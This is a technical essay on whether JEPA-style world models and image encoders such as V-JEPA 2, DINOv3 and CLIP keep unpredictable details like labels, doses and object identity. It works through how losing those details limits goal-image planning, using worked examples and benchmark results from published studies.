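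A nonlinear encoder may not keep the label even then, because it can fill the spare dimensions with functions of the position. Klindt and colleagues rank the features of a simplified world by predictability. Their formula applies to the parcel if its position is Gaussian and changes in the same way as the variables in their world. The most predictable functions of the position are then uncorrelated polynomials with $R^2$ values of $0.9$, $0.9^2$, $0.9^3$ and so on. Even the tenth has an $R^2$ of about 0.35, so it adds less prediction error than the label would. VICReg permits this because it constrains only variances and correlations. SIGReg should discourage it, since a number and its square don't have a joint Gaussian distribution, but Klindt and colleagues leave open what happens when the latent has more dimensions than the world has variables.

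Pendharkar (2026), in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, tested whether a bigger latent helps. In images of 12 by 12 pixels, a corner patch showed a bit that changed at random and determined which action earned a reward, while the background moved predictably. A probe on a JEPA's latents read the bit correctly 51% of the time, which is about chance. Increasing the latent from 16 to 1,024 dimensions raised this only to 56%, though a model that reconstructed pixels reached 100%. The JEPA hadn't collapsed, since its latents varied in roughly 40 directions. The padding effect probably explains the result, because every function of the background was perfectly predictable and the bit was not.

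In a similar environment, Pendharkar made the bit constant instead of random, and the JEPA kept it perfectly. The bit was equally relevant in both cases, so the difference came from its predictability. But as with Sobal's dots, being predictable did not guarantee that the bit would be kept. When the agent's action determined the next bit, even a JEPA that received the action as input scored only 51%.

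An important exception to this pessimism about labels, which Levy and colleagues point out, is that in the real world an unpredictable detail can help to predict something else. Nobody may know when a traffic light will change, for example, but its present colour helps to predict whether a cyclist will ride or stop. The parcel's features and those in the linear analysis by Littwin and colleagues are independent, so neither covers this case.

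In the parcel example, the parcel's next position on the sorting line might depend on its label, so that the position can be predicted with an $R^2$ of 0.9 if the encoder keeps the label and 0 if it doesn't. With 100 slots, the total loss is still 98.3 if the latent includes the label, but it rises to 99.2 if it doesn't. Training now favors keeping the label, even though the label is as unpredictable as before.

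Levy and colleagues tested the idea with two photographs and a coloured light. At each step, a new picture replaced one of the photographs. The light's next colour was always random, but the researchers varied how often its current colour determined which photograph would change. The more often it did, the better a probe could read the light's colour from the latent. They used a latent of only three numbers and haven't measured the effect in large models trained on natural video. Still, their result suggests that a label that affects what happens in the training videos is less likely to be dropped than one that only a person reads.

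### What the context shows

The assumed $R^2$ of 0 for the label is reasonable if no visible patch shows the label. If an earlier frame shows it, the predictor can copy it forward, and the $R^2$ is close to 1. Similarly, a predictor can copy the face of a die that has landed, but it can't infer the face before the throw.

Like Sobal's fixed noise, a label that stays in view is constant within a video and differs between videos. This property let the noise take over the latent, so it could also preserve a useful label. The label would still have to compete with everything else that stays constant, including the noise.

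V-JEPA's training prevents much of this copying. Its masks cover the same blocks of the picture in every frame of a clip, so a label that stays inside a masked block is hidden in every frame. V-JEPA 2 kept this approach. V-JEPA 2-AC was later trained on frames in which labels could be visible, but its encoder was frozen, so this training couldn't restore anything the encoder had already dropped.

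The designers had a good reason to prevent copying. Xie and Alanwar also trained small V-JEPA-style models on videos of human actions to compare several kinds of mask. Masks that hid whole frames, which let a model copy from the frames before and after, gave the worst action recognition. With half of each clip hidden, they scored 33.7%, while masks that hid four blocks throughout the clip scored 41.7%. Making copying easy in order to preserve labels might therefore produce a worse encoder for other purposes.

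Small changes to the context can have large effects. With V-JEPA's own block masks, the models scored 36.0%. Making 100 of the hidden patches inside the blocks visible raised the score to 48.7%, while hiding 100 more patches outside the blocks lowered it to 33.7%. These scores measure how well the models recognise actions, so we can't use them to determine which mask is best for labels.

What an encoder keeps also depends on the time between context and target. Levy and colleagues note that a feature may barely change over a short interval but change a lot over a longer one, so an encoder can keep it at one interval and lose it at another. Klindt and colleagues saw something like this with a simulated two-joint arm. When they trained an encoder on pairs of consecutive frames from recorded behaviour, a linear readout recovered one joint's angle with an $R^2$ of 0.71 and the other's with an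 $R^2$ of about 0. With pairs eight frames apart, the values were 0.80 and 0.78. The recordings broke several of the theory's assumptions, so the time gap may not fully explain the difference.

### Goals that share a latent

If the encoder learns to drop the label completely, it gives the same latent to photographs of two parcels that differ only in their labels. This collision puts a strict limit on what any planner can achieve.

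The latent cost depends on the goal image only through its latent $z_g$, so two goal images with the same $z_g$ give every sequence of actions the same cost. The planner therefore chooses any given plan with the same probability for both images. Planning again after each action doesn't help, because the camera shows the scene, not the person's intention.

Now take $n$ goal images that share a latent, and suppose that each needs a different outcome, so that no single result satisfies two of them. Let $q_i$ be the probability that the robot produces the outcome for goal $i$. These probabilities don't depend on which image the person supplied, and they add up to at most 1. If the person is equally likely to want any of the $n$ goals, and the starting scene gives no hint of which, then

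$$\text{success rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i \leq \frac{1}{n}$$

With four such parcels, the robot can deliver the right one at most a quarter of the time on average. A longer search or a perfect predictor wouldn't help, and neither would a better cost function that still received only the latent. The robot would need information about the goal from somewhere else.

The bound applies exactly only if the latents are identical. An encoder that outputs hundreds of thousands of numbers will rarely produce the same ones for two different photographs, so some trace of the label usually survives, though it may not be enough to affect the plan.

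### Details that count for too little

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a wrong label changes the latent by 0.05 and placing a parcel 2 cm from its intended position changes it by 0.4. The robot can either place the wrong parcel in exactly the intended position or place the right one 2 cm away from it.

| Result | Latent cost |
|---|---|
| Wrong parcel, exactly in place | 0.05 |
| Right parcel, 2 cm away | 0.4 |

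The planner chooses the wrong parcel. If the cost grows in proportion to the distance, it chooses the right one only when the robot can place that parcel within 2.5 mm. The label is an outweighed detail, which a probe might read perfectly well but which has too little effect on the cost. This can be fixed within the latent, since multiplying the label's contribution by more than 8 would make the planner choose the right parcel. The same fix would not work for a collision, where the contribution is zero.

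Accurate prediction doesn't ensure that a detail has enough weight. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Social-JEPA*, show that if a JEPA predicts perfectly, any invertible linear transformation $A$ of its latents does too. The new encoder and predictor are

$$E_A(x) = A\,E(x), \qquad P_A(s) = A\,P(A^{-1}s)$$

One such transformation divides the number that represents the label by ten and leaves the rest of the representation unchanged. The predictions remain perfect, but a wrong label now adds only a tenth as much to the latent cost.

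An anti-collapse term such as SIGReg restricts this freedom by evening out the spread of the representations across directions. Klindt and colleagues prove that if an encoder recovers all the variables of their Gaussian world up to a rotation, planning in latent space gives the same plans as planning with the true variables, provided that the cost treats all directions alike. In that ideal case, a wrong label could add more to the cost than a small position error. If parcel positions have a standard deviation of 20 cm, an error of 2 cm is 0.1 standard deviations, whereas two random values of a Gaussian label differ by about 1.1 standard deviations on average. But the weights would still depend on how much each variable varies in the training data. Someone who would accept the right parcel anywhere on the bench would want different weights.

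V-JEPA 2-AC is further from the ideal, since its encoder is trained without a term that equalises the spread, and a small label occupies only one or two of the 256 patches in its planning objective. Moving the parcel changes every patch that it leaves or enters, so the parcel's position affects the objective much more than its label does.

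## Written text: labels, names and numbers

Suppose a nurse gives a robot a photograph of a filled medicine tray as its goal. Another photograph, meant for a different patient, shows the same boxes in the same places and lighting, except that one is labeled 50 mg instead of 5 mg. The extra zero changes very few pixels, but it matters more to the nurse than anything else in the picture.

If both photographs have the same latent, the robot can choose the right box at most half the time on average. If the latents differ slightly, a box a few millimetres out of place may still affect the latent more than the zero does.

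The zero may already be unreadable in the picture the encoder receives. Suppose the tray is 40 cm wide and fills a frame of 256 by 256 pixels, a size used in V-JEPA 2. Each pixel then covers about 1.6 mm, so a digit 3 mm tall is only two pixels high, too small for anyone to read. For the digit to be ten pixels high, the camera would have to take a close-up of an area about 8 cm wide. A sharper camera doesn't help if the software shrinks its picture to the same size.

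### Prose, codes and doses

People label things mostly to give readers information they couldn't get by looking at the thing. This makes text the clearest counterexample to the idea that unpredictable details aren't needed.

Not all text is hard to predict. Claude Shannon estimated in 1951, from experiments in which people guessed the next letter of a passage, that ordinary English carries roughly one bit of information per letter. A letter chosen at random would carry $\log_2 26 \approx 4.7$ bits. A random six-digit code carries

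$$\log_2 10^6 \approx 19.9 \text{ bits}$$

and someone who knows the first five digits still has no clue to the sixth. The table compares some things that might appear on a medicine box. Except for the prose, it assumes that all the possibilities are equally likely and that nothing else in the picture gives a hint.

| Text | Information |
|---|---|
| Six letters of ordinary prose | about 6 bits |
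| Six random letters | 28.2 bits |
| Six-digit batch number | 19.9 bits |
| Expiry month within the next three years | 5.2 bits |
| One of four doses | 2 bits |

An encoder like V-JEPA 2's has plenty of capacity for any of these details, but the training loss doesn't depend on how many bits each one contains. As with the parcel's features, keeping an unpredictable two-bit dose adds as much to the loss as keeping one number that encodes the whole batch code.

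Some text can be predicted from its surroundings. A red octagon by the road nearly always has STOP written on it, so a predictor could fill in the word even if a mask hid it. Half of a familiar logo is enough to predict the other half. If a manufacturer prints its 5 mg boxes in green and its 50 mg boxes in red, a robot can infer the dose from the colour and will do well until the manufacturer changes the design. An encoder might therefore keep a brand name that appeared thousands of times in its training images and lose the batch number printed beside it.

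An encoder can also learn to keep text that helps to predict something else, as the coloured light did in the experiment by Levy and colleagues. For example, a road sign may help to predict where the cars will go. The dose on a box has no effect on how the box slides across a table, so training on ordinary videos of people handling boxes does little to make an encoder keep the dose.

### What encoders learn without captions

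Most of the evidence about text comes from models related to JEPA world models. The best known are DINOv2 and DINOv3, image encoders that Meta trained without captions. They learn to produce matching latents for different crops of the same picture and to predict the latents of hidden patches. As in V-JEPA 2, a running-average copy of the network supplies the targets. But these encoders don't predict future frames or the results of actions, and the tests below don't measure planning.

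The usual comparison is with encoders trained on captioned images. Training CLIP, the best-known example, moves the latent of an image toward that of its caption and away from those of other captions. This encourages the encoder to read text in images, because captions often repeat words that appear in the picture. Maini, Goyal and Lipton found in *T-MARS* (2023) that nearly 40% of the images in LAION, a large collection of captioned web images, contain text that overlaps significantly with the caption.

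In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) compared their largest model with the largest DINOv2 and with PE-core, a caption-trained encoder, on six collections of signs, logos and products that require some character recognition. The numbers are percentages of images classified correctly.

| Test | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | PE-core |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 78.2 | 87.5 | 94.8 |
| Logo-2K+ | 52.9 | 86.0 | 93.2 |
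| FlickrLogos-32 | 83.6 | 86.3 | 99.0 |
| RP2K (products) | 91.4 | 94.7 | 93.1 |
| Products-10K | 70.8 | 74.5 | 80.6 |
| SOProducts | 57.6 | 65.2 | 80.7 |

DINOv3 scored higher than DINOv2 on every dataset in this comparison, by 33 points on Logo-2K+, but it beat PE-core only on RP2K. The researchers attribute the shortfall against PE-core to training without pairs of images and text, which they say makes "learning glyph associations" much harder. That phrase presumably means connecting the shapes of letters with what they stand for. DINOv3 easily beat PE-core at recognising particular artworks and landmarks, so it isn't bad at fine detail in general.

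These are easy tests of reading, because a classifier can recognise a logo from its shape and colours without reading the letters. The traffic signs are most like the medicine tray, because several of the classes are speed limits that differ only in the number, but the published score doesn't show how many of the errors involved those signs.

PE-core and DINOv3 also learned from different images, so captions may not explain the whole gap. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, removed this difference by training a CLIP and a DINO encoder from scratch on the same 10 million images, with the same network and number of passes. The two classified ImageNet pictures about equally well (65.8% for CLIP and 66.4% for DINO). The researchers then joined each encoder to a language model, trained both systems identically, and tested them on 20 sets of multiple-choice questions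 about images.

On the two sets that mainly require reading text in pictures, OCRVQA and TextVQA, the CLIP system averaged 47.5% and the DINO system 40.0%. They were nearly equal on most other questions, including those about documents and charts, where CLIP scored 33.2% and DINO 33.1%. The near tie on documents and charts is odd if captions teach an encoder to read. Perhaps neither system could read the documents well enough for the captions to matter. Both encoders were small and had been trained on pictures of only 224 by 224 pixels.

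Another experiment by Liu and colleagues is closer to what a planner does, because it uses distances between latents. They looked for pairs of images whose latents were very similar in either CLIP or DINO, but not in both. The pairs that were similar only in CLIP tended to share a kind of object or the same written words, while those similar only in DINO tended to share colours and visual style. A planner that used DINO's latents might therefore choose a box of the right colour over a box with the right words on it.

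### Training on images full of text

The choice of training images can make up for the lack of captions. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong, LeCun and colleagues (2025) used two billion web images to train both CLIP and Web-DINO, a family of encoders that follow DINOv2's method. They also trained Web-DINO on two smaller selections, one of only images containing text and one of only charts, tables and documents. All the encoders in the table have about two billion parameters and processed two billion examples, so the one trained on the smallest selection processed each image nearly 80 times. The scores are from question-answering tests, again with a language model attached.

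| Encoder | Training images | OCRBench | TextVQA | ChartQA | DocVQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | All, with captions | 32.9 | 52.6 | 32.8 | 26.0 | 36.1 |
| Web-DINO | All | 15.6 | 49.2 | 23.3 | 19.0 | 26.8 |
| Web-DINO | With text (50.3%) | 27.3 | 51.3 | 31.4 | 23.0 | 33.2 |
| Web-DINO | Charts, tables, documents (1.3%) | 29.4 | 52.8 | 47.5 | 32.0 | 40.4 |

Changing only the selection of images moved Web-DINO from nine points behind CLIP to four points ahead. All three Web-DINO rows have the same training objective, so the objective alone can't have determined how much text was lost.

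Much of the average gain came from questions about charts. TextVQA, which asks about text in photographs and is the closest of the four to a label on a box, rose by only 3.6 points, and CLIP still scored slightly higher on OCRBench. The process also relied indirectly on language, because the team used a vision-language model to find the images with text.

More training and larger pictures helped too. Text and charts were the only category that kept improving as a Web-DINO encoder with seven billion parameters trained on more images, from one billion up to eight billion. At 224 by 224 pixels, the final model averaged 39.4 on the text and chart questions, about the same as the 39.5 of SigLIP, a strong caption-trained encoder. After some further training at 518 by 518 pixels, it reached 55.1, while DINOv2 scored only 21.2 at that size.

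Fan and colleagues also tested a real JEPA, I-JEPA, which scored 21.2 on the same questions. The masked autoencoder, which predicts pixels, scored 20.6, so I-JEPA's low score is weak evidence against latent prediction. Both models learned from ImageNet collections, which consist mainly of pictures of objects, and saw far fewer examples than Web-DINO. Low scores like these may mostly reflect a shortage of text in the training images.

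### Word meaning from pictures alone

Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026) found in *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* that the two largest DINOv3 models place words with related meanings near each other, even though the models were trained without captions or labels.

The researchers printed each of 1,481 words and names on the same 96 photographs. From the latent of each printed photograph, they subtracted the latent of a control image, which had a scrambled patch in place of the letters. They averaged the 96 differences for each word and subtracted the average for the whole vocabulary, which left one list of numbers per word. They could then check, for example, whether a country's capital was among the ten items nearest to the country's name, out of 1,560 others that included some made-up words. This would happen by chance 0.6% of the time.

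| Encoder | Capital found | Synonym found | Word with one letter changed found |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-7B | 60% | 10% | 62% |
| DINOv3-H | 60% | 6% | 61% |
| DINOv3-L | 12% | 1% | 82% |
| DINOv2, largest | 0% | 1% | 37% |
| Web-DINO, 1 billion parameters | 0% | 1% | 55% |
| CLIP-B | 55% | 20% | 85% |
| Untrained network | 2% | 1% | 33% |

In DINOv3-H, the nearest word to "germany" was "berlin", while in the largest DINOv2 it was "meatloaf". DINOv3-H also connected words with pictures of the things they name. The researchers compared the names of 200 kinds of object with the average latents of photographs of 1,000 kinds, and for more than half of the names, the closest match was the right kind.

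This result is strong evidence against any simple claim that latent prediction discards text. To place "germany" next to "berlin", an encoder has to distinguish those words from hundreds of others, and nothing about their shapes connects them. Size alone doesn't explain the result, since other image-only encoders with a billion parameters or more didn't group related words this way.

Gjølbye and colleagues do not establish where the structure comes from. DINOv3's training images came mainly from public Instagram posts, in which words often appear next to related pictures or other words. If the word "Berlin" on a photograph helps predict what else the photograph shows, training favors keeping the word in the representation.

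Measuring meaning doesn't help with the medicine tray, because all that matters in a batch number is its digits. The last column of the table is more relevant to a dose. Words that differ by one letter, such as "torch" and "touch", often have nearby latents even in an untrained network, because most of their pixels are the same. A planner needs the latents for "5 mg" and "50 mg" to be far apart, and knowing that both are amounts of medicine doesn't separate them.

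The method also averages over 96 backgrounds, whereas a robot usually gets one goal picture. With four pictures per word, DINOv3-H found about 2% of the synonyms, compared with 6% for the full set. The latents contain the information, but much of it may be weak in any single picture.

### Reading and guessing

A score from an encoder joined to a language model can overstate or understate how well the encoder captures text. The language model can guess poorly captured words from context, or fail to use text that is in the latent.

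In *DV-SFT*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built two tests to separate reading from guessing, each with 500 images. The first shows ordinary news text, and the second shows meaningless sequences of words drawn at random according to how common they are. A model can guess that "minister" follows "prime" in the news text, but in the random sequences it can't use one word to predict the next.

They used these tests to compare two ways of fine-tuning vision-language models. The standard way trains a model only on answers to questions. Their own method also trains it to name the word in a given patch of the image. Their method did better on both tests. Its advantage was larger on the random words, probably because guessing hid some of the difference on the news text. They kept the visual encoder frozen, so the improvement came from better use of the same latents.

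Even randomly chosen words can be partly guessed, since anyone who can read "medic_ne" knows the missing letter. But the gap in "48_920" could hold any of ten digits, so a test meant for doses and batch numbers should use random digits.

Conversely, models fail to use available text often enough that separate text readers still help. In *Found but Not Read* (2026), Xia, Cheng and colleagues added a text reader's output to the page images, which raised accuracy on questions about documents by 13 to 16 points, even though the system had already retrieved nearly every page it needed.

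V-JEPA encoders show a similar gap with motion. *V-JEPA-LM* (Kim, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested whether models could tell if a video clip had been sped up or slowed down. A linear probe on the frozen V-JEPA latents was right 87% of the time, but a language model given the same latents and trained on captions and questions answered at chance. After training on clips where the answer depended on speed, the language model was right 93% of the time. Likewise, a system that fails a reading test may have an encoder that kept the text.

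There is no comparable pair of numbers for V-JEPA and text. Kim and colleagues did not test reading because, they say, text recognition "lies outside what the encoder was built for". The benchmarks they list for Meta's own V-JEPA language models cover motion, the order of events and physical understanding, but not reading.

### JEPAs trained on handwriting

*Handwritten Text Recognition Lives in the High-Pixel Variance Subspace* (2026) provides the most direct evidence about latent prediction and text. Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza adapted the training methods of I-JEPA and V-JEPA 2 to images of handwritten lines and compared them with other methods using the same network and data. They tested on six collections in five languages, from medieval German to modern English.

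After training, they froze each encoder and used two kinds of probe to transcribe the text. The linear probe predicts each character from the latent at its position. The sequence probe is a small network that combines information from the whole line, in both directions. The table shows the average character error rate, which is roughly the number of wrong, missing or extra characters per 100.

| Training method | Sequence probe | Linear probe |
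|---|---|---|
| Masked autoencoder (predicts pixels) | 5.5% | 11.2% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 10.6% | 37.2% |
| SigLIP (trained with transcriptions) | 14.5% | 44.0% |
| I-JEPA | 14.7% | 53.7% |

The JEPAs' latents still contained information about the text. The sequence probe read about nine in ten characters correctly from V-JEPA 2's latents. But the information was spread along the line in a form that a simple probe couldn't use well, and some of it seems to have been missing. Replacing the sequence probe with a 200-million-parameter language model lowered V-JEPA 2's error rate only slightly, to 10.5%.

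A character error rate of 10.6% may be tolerable for a letter from a relative, but it is poor for a code. If errors were independent, a six-character code would be read correctly with probability $0.894^6 \approx 0.51$ for V-JEPA 2, compared with 0.71 for the masked autoencoder. Accuracy on real codes could be lower, because the sequence probe can learn which letters usually follow each other in words, which doesn't help with random characters.

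Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza conclude that JEPAs discard the low-level detail that transcription depends on, but their results suggest that this loss depends heavily on the training data. The table is for encoders that learned from real handwriting. When the encoders learned from 12.5 million computer-generated lines instead, the error rates were nearly the same, at about 8.7% for V-JEPA 2 and 8.4% for the masked autoencoder. Switching to real handwriting made the masked autoencoder better and both JEPAs worse. The researchers attribute this to the training objectives, but the real collection was also far smaller, so the JEPAs may have needed more data.

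Text fills the whole frame in these images, and nearly everything that varies between them is ink, so an encoder has little else to represent. In a picture of a medicine tray, the dose would share the latent with the boxes, the table and the light. The researchers also used only one size of network, trained it once per method and tested only Latin script.

Even a perfect transcription wouldn't be enough to predict what a planner would do, because text that a probe can recover only by combining information from the whole line may contribute very little to the latent cost.

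None of these studies gave a robot two goal pictures that differed only in their text. A first check wouldn't need a robot. Someone could photograph the tray with the 5 mg box and then with the 50 mg box, then put the first box back and take two more pictures, one with the box 5 mm out of place and one under a dimmer lamp. Encoding the four pictures would show how far each change moves the latent. If the wrong dose moves it less than the dimmer lamp does, the nurse shouldn't rely on the photograph.

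## This object or any such object: identity and category

Someone photographs a mug on their desk and gives the picture to a household robot as its goal. The mug is now on a kitchen shelf, next to another of the same size and colour, and neither has any writing on it. The robot could bring the wrong mug and still put it in exactly the right place on the desk.

Whether it's the wrong one depends on what the person had in mind.

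| What the person wants | What would be wrong | What tells them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Any mug | A bowl | Category |
| The mug with the chipped rim | An unchipped mug of the same design | Appearance |
| Their own mug, one of two new ones from the same box | The other new mug | History |

An encoder can lose differences in category or appearance, but a difference in history alone was never in the image for it to lose. If the two new mugs changed places, a photograph of them would look the same, so even an encoder that kept every pixel would produce the same latent. A robot asked for one person's mug, with only the picture to go on, would bring the right one half the time on average.

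Category is the easiest of the three for current encoders, though some objects only look like members of a category. *Can Modern Vision Models Understand the Difference Between an Object and a Look-alike?* (2025) collected about 1,200 pictures of real objects and of toys, sculptures and drawings that resemble them. The researchers used the pictures to find a direction in CLIP's latent space that runs from real objects to look-alikes, so CLIP's latents contain this difference. Most of the recent evidence is about appearance.

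### Landmarks and artworks

Retrieval is the usual test of whether an encoder can recognise a particular thing. A program ranks a large collection of photographs by how similar their latents are to the latent of a chosen photograph, then checks whether other photographs of the same thing come first. Retrieval is more like planning than probing is, because it uses distances between latents and requires no training.

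Siméoni and colleagues ran retrieval tests on landmarks in Oxford and Paris, artworks from the Metropolitan Museum in New York (Met), and modern street views of Amsterdam that had to be matched with archive photographs (AmsterTime). A score of 100 means all the correct pictures come first. Confident wrong answers also lower the Met score. The table gives the harder version of the test for Oxford and Paris.

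| Encoder | Trained with captions | Oxford | Paris | Met | AmsterTime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 | Yes | 25.1 | 60.9 | 13.9 or 0.0 | 15.5 |
| PE-core | Yes | 32.7 | 68.9 | 10.6 | 23.1 |
| Web-DINO | No | 31.2 | 80.3 | 35.2 | 30.6 |
| DINOv2 | No | 58.2 | 84.6 | 44.6 | 48.9 |
| DINOv3 | No | 60.7 | 87.1 | 55.4 | 56.5 |

(The paper gives both Met scores for SigLIP 2, in different tables.)

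DINOv3 beats both caption-trained encoders on every test, and its AmsterTime score is more than double PE-core's. But PE-core was usually ahead on text.

Part of the lead comes from the choice of training images. *DINOv2* (2023) describes searching a large pool of web images for ones that resembled those in chosen datasets. According to a list that Fan and colleagues reproduce, those datasets included Google Landmarks, Met, AmsterTime, Oxford and Paris. Together they account for about 12.7 million of DINOv2's 142 million training images. An encoder trained on so many landmarks and artworks has an advantage in recognising them.

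DINOv3's designers also searched for images that resembled chosen datasets, but they measured how much the selection mattered. In shorter training runs, a model trained on unselected web images scored 63.3 on Paris, and one trained on the full selection scored 85.9. A third model, trained on images selected only to cover the web's visual concepts evenly, scored 85.2, so most of the gain didn't require images that resembled the test.

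Web-DINO is a better check, because Fan and colleagues trained it on web images without seeking out ones similar to those in these datasets. It scored well below DINOv2 but beat SigLIP 2 on all four tests and PE-core on three. The advantage of training without captions therefore seems real, though smaller than DINOv3's scores suggest.

### What captions leave out

The way these encoders learn may explain this. Suppose two photographs show different white mugs, both captioned "a white mug on a table". Training on captions moves the latents of both photographs toward that caption's latent, which rewards the encoder for treating the mugs alike. Encoding a chip in one mug's rim helps only if a caption mentions it.

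DINO-style training takes two crops of one photograph and rewards the encoder for giving them matching outputs, while other loss terms keep the outputs for different photographs apart. DINOv3 does this partly by sorting the crops into 256,000 groups that it learns during training, far more than most people have names for. If the photograph shows a chipped mug and the chip is visible in both crops, the chip helps the encoder match them. Anything else that distinguishes the photograph, such as the pattern of the tablecloth, also helps, so this training doesn't specifically teach the encoder to recognise the mug.

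If this explanation is right, captions should help when the differences between things have names. Liu and colleagues trained CLIP and DINO on the same images and found this for cars and birds. A linear probe identified a car's model 74.7% of the time from CLIP's latents and 54.1% of the time from DINO's. For bird species, the figures were 52.3% and 43.0%. But for flowers, DINO was slightly ahead, at 80.7% to 78.7%.

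Kordopatis-Zilos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) ran a larger retrieval test in *ILIAS*. They photographed 1,000 particular objects, from buildings to toys, and mixed the photographs with about 100 million from Flickr. To avoid accidental matches, they chose objects that weren't public until after the Flickr collection ended in 2014. They scored each encoder twice, first with its latents unchanged and then with one linear layer on top, trained on images of other objects.

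| Encoder (large version) | Training images | Latents unchanged | With linear layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 400 million | 9.4 | 15.2 |
| DINOv2 | 142 million | 15.3 | 15.3 |
| SigLIP | 10 billion | 19.6 | 28.9 |
| SigLIP 2 | 10 billion | 20.8 | 31.3 |

The best encoders here were trained with captions, but they also had about 70 times as many training images as DINOv2. DINOv2 beat the original CLIP despite training on fewer images. The choice of objects probably helped the caption-trained encoders too, because the researchers looked for unusual shapes, colours and textures, which are easy to describe. When the researchers searched with a detailed written description, SigLIP 2 scored 19.8, almost as high as with a photograph. DINOv2 did better than SigLIP on sculptures and architecture.

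The last column matters for planning. A linear layer can only mix and reweight the numbers already in a latent, so SigLIP 2's latents must have contained much more about identity than their distances reflected, which makes identity an outweighed detail. A planner that uses plain latent distance doesn't have that layer, and without it even the best encoder scored only 20.8. The main weaknesses were small objects and cluttered backgrounds, so a mug on a crowded kitchen shelf would probably be hard to identify.

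### Three hundred bronze dwarves

ILIAS deliberately avoids objects that closely resemble others. By contrast, many of the several hundred small bronze dwarves in Wrocław, Poland, were made in series that share one style. In *Which Dwarf Is This?*, Kargın (2026) collected 1,691 photographs of 306 of the dwarves and tested 13 frozen encoders on them. The table compares encoders of similar size, with results in percentages.

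| Encoder | Correct statue ranked first | Same, with a new photographer | Missing statue mistaken for another |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 94.4 | 85.2 | 7.7 |
| DINOv2 | 93.1 | 81.8 | 19.6 |
| SigLIP 2 | 91.2 | 75.0 | 27.7 |
| CLIP | 82.9 | 54.1 | 59.1 |

These scores are high for such similar objects, and SigLIP 2 is close behind the encoders trained without captions. The gap widens in the second column, where Kargın removed every reference picture by the person who took the test photograph. Pictures by one photographer often share a camera, angle and weather, and CLIP seems to have relied on these cues more than the others did.

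Most of DINOv2's drop in that column came from having fewer reference pictures. It found the right statue 92.2% of the time when at least six pictures of it remained, but only 60.4% of the time when there was just one, as there would be if someone set a goal with a single photograph.

The last column covers cases where the right statue isn't among the candidates. Retrieval always returns a nearest match, so Kargın had the program reject an answer if the best and second-best statues scored too similarly. With the threshold set to accept 90% of the photographs whose statue was present, DINOv3 still gave a wrong name to 7.7% of those whose statue was missing. The planners in the earlier sections lack even this safeguard. If the right mug is in the dishwasher, a plan that fetches the similar one may have the lowest latent cost.

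Look-alikes caused the most frequent individual mix-ups, but only 13.8% of DINOv2's errors were between statues of the same family. In some of the other errors, the picture was mostly background.

I-JEPA, the only JEPA in the comparison, ranked the correct statue first just 55.6% of the time, although its network was larger than those in the table. The masked autoencoder scored 46.8%. This fits the explanation above, since I-JEPA learns to fill in hidden parts of an image and its training doesn't directly reward telling one photograph from another. But Kargın averaged I-JEPA's patch latents into one list per image, which is known to work poorly for such models. V-JEPA 2-AC compares patches one by one, so its planner might make better use of similar latents.

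Comparing patches one by one also has a drawback, because patches that don't show the object still count toward the latent cost. If a frame of 256 by 256 pixels shows 80 cm of shelf, a mug 8 cm wide covers about four of the 256 patches, and a chip 1 cm wide is three pixels across.

Camera angle can also affect an encoder's latent more than the contents of the scene do. *Same Space or Not* (2026) tested whether encoders could identify which of four views contradicts the others, taking the view whose latent was least similar to the rest as the encoder's answer. The CLIP encoders scored between 19% and 22%, below the 25% expected from guessing. On questions labelled "Swap", presumably because two objects trade places, they scored between 5% and 10%. Scores that far below chance suggest that something else, probably the viewpoint, regularly made a correct view's latent the least similar.

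### Robots and personal objects

The best-known tests of planning with goal images don't show whether a robot can choose between look-alike objects. DINO-WM, a world model that plans with DINOv2's latents, is often tested on PushT, in which a round pusher moves a single T-shaped block. The tests of V-JEPA 2-AC varied the position of a cup or a box, sometimes in cluttered scenes, but the results don't include a choice between two similar cups. *LeWorldModel* lists navigation, motion planning and manipulation among its tasks, without mentioning look-alikes. DINO-WM might do well at such a choice, given DINOv2's retrieval scores, but success rates on PushT don't measure that ability.

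More direct evidence comes from vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements without planning toward a goal image. Lee, Mo and Han (2025), in *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting*, put three objects of the same kind, such as slippers, in front of a real robot arm and asked it to select the user's own. The model, π0.5, succeeded in 30% of trials, close to the one third expected from random choice, which suggests that it treated "my slipper" as "a slipper".

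Their remedy starts with about five photographs of the user's object, for example a slipper. One program finds every slipper in the camera image, and DINOv2 compares each of them with the photographs. Each photograph counts as one vote for the slipper most similar to it. The system then tints the slipper with the most votes and rewrites the instruction to match, so that "my slipper" might become "the red slipper". This raised the success rate from 30% to 80%, while methods based on text reached 40% to 45%. When the robot also had to put the object somewhere, the success rate rose from 18.8% to 58.8%.

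Lee and colleagues also tried teaching the model a new word for each object. In question-answering tests, the model matched the word to the right object more than 95% of the time, but the word improved the robot's behaviour much less than the tint did. In a simulated test with three bags, for example, the robot chose the right one in 34% of trials without help, 51% with the learned word and 89% with the tint.

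The system still failed in about a third of the real-world trials. In half of those failures, it had highlighted different objects in different camera views. The robot had three views of the same table but did not check that it had identified the same slipper as the user's in each one.

### Identical objects with different histories

Two water glasses from the same set look alike after a guest has drunk from one of them, but the other guests care which is which. The same is true of a used syringe and a clean one, or two identical suitcases with different owners. To distinguish such objects, a robot has to keep track of where each one has been, or somebody has to tell it.

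Tracking over short periods works fairly well. Lee and colleagues located the user's object once, at the start of each trial, and then used a video tracker, which kept tracking the right object through several seconds when it was completely hidden. Siméoni and colleagues tracked objects using DINOv3's latents. They marked the objects in the first frame of a video and followed them by finding similar patches in later frames. On the DAVIS videos, DINOv3 scored 83.3 out of 100 for matching the objects' true outlines, compared with 62.9 for SigLIP 2 and 49.8 for PE-core. On MOSE, which has more crowded scenes, DINOv3's score fell to 55.6. In most of the settings the researchers tried, a patch could match only patches near its own position, so the method relied partly on objects not moving far between frames.

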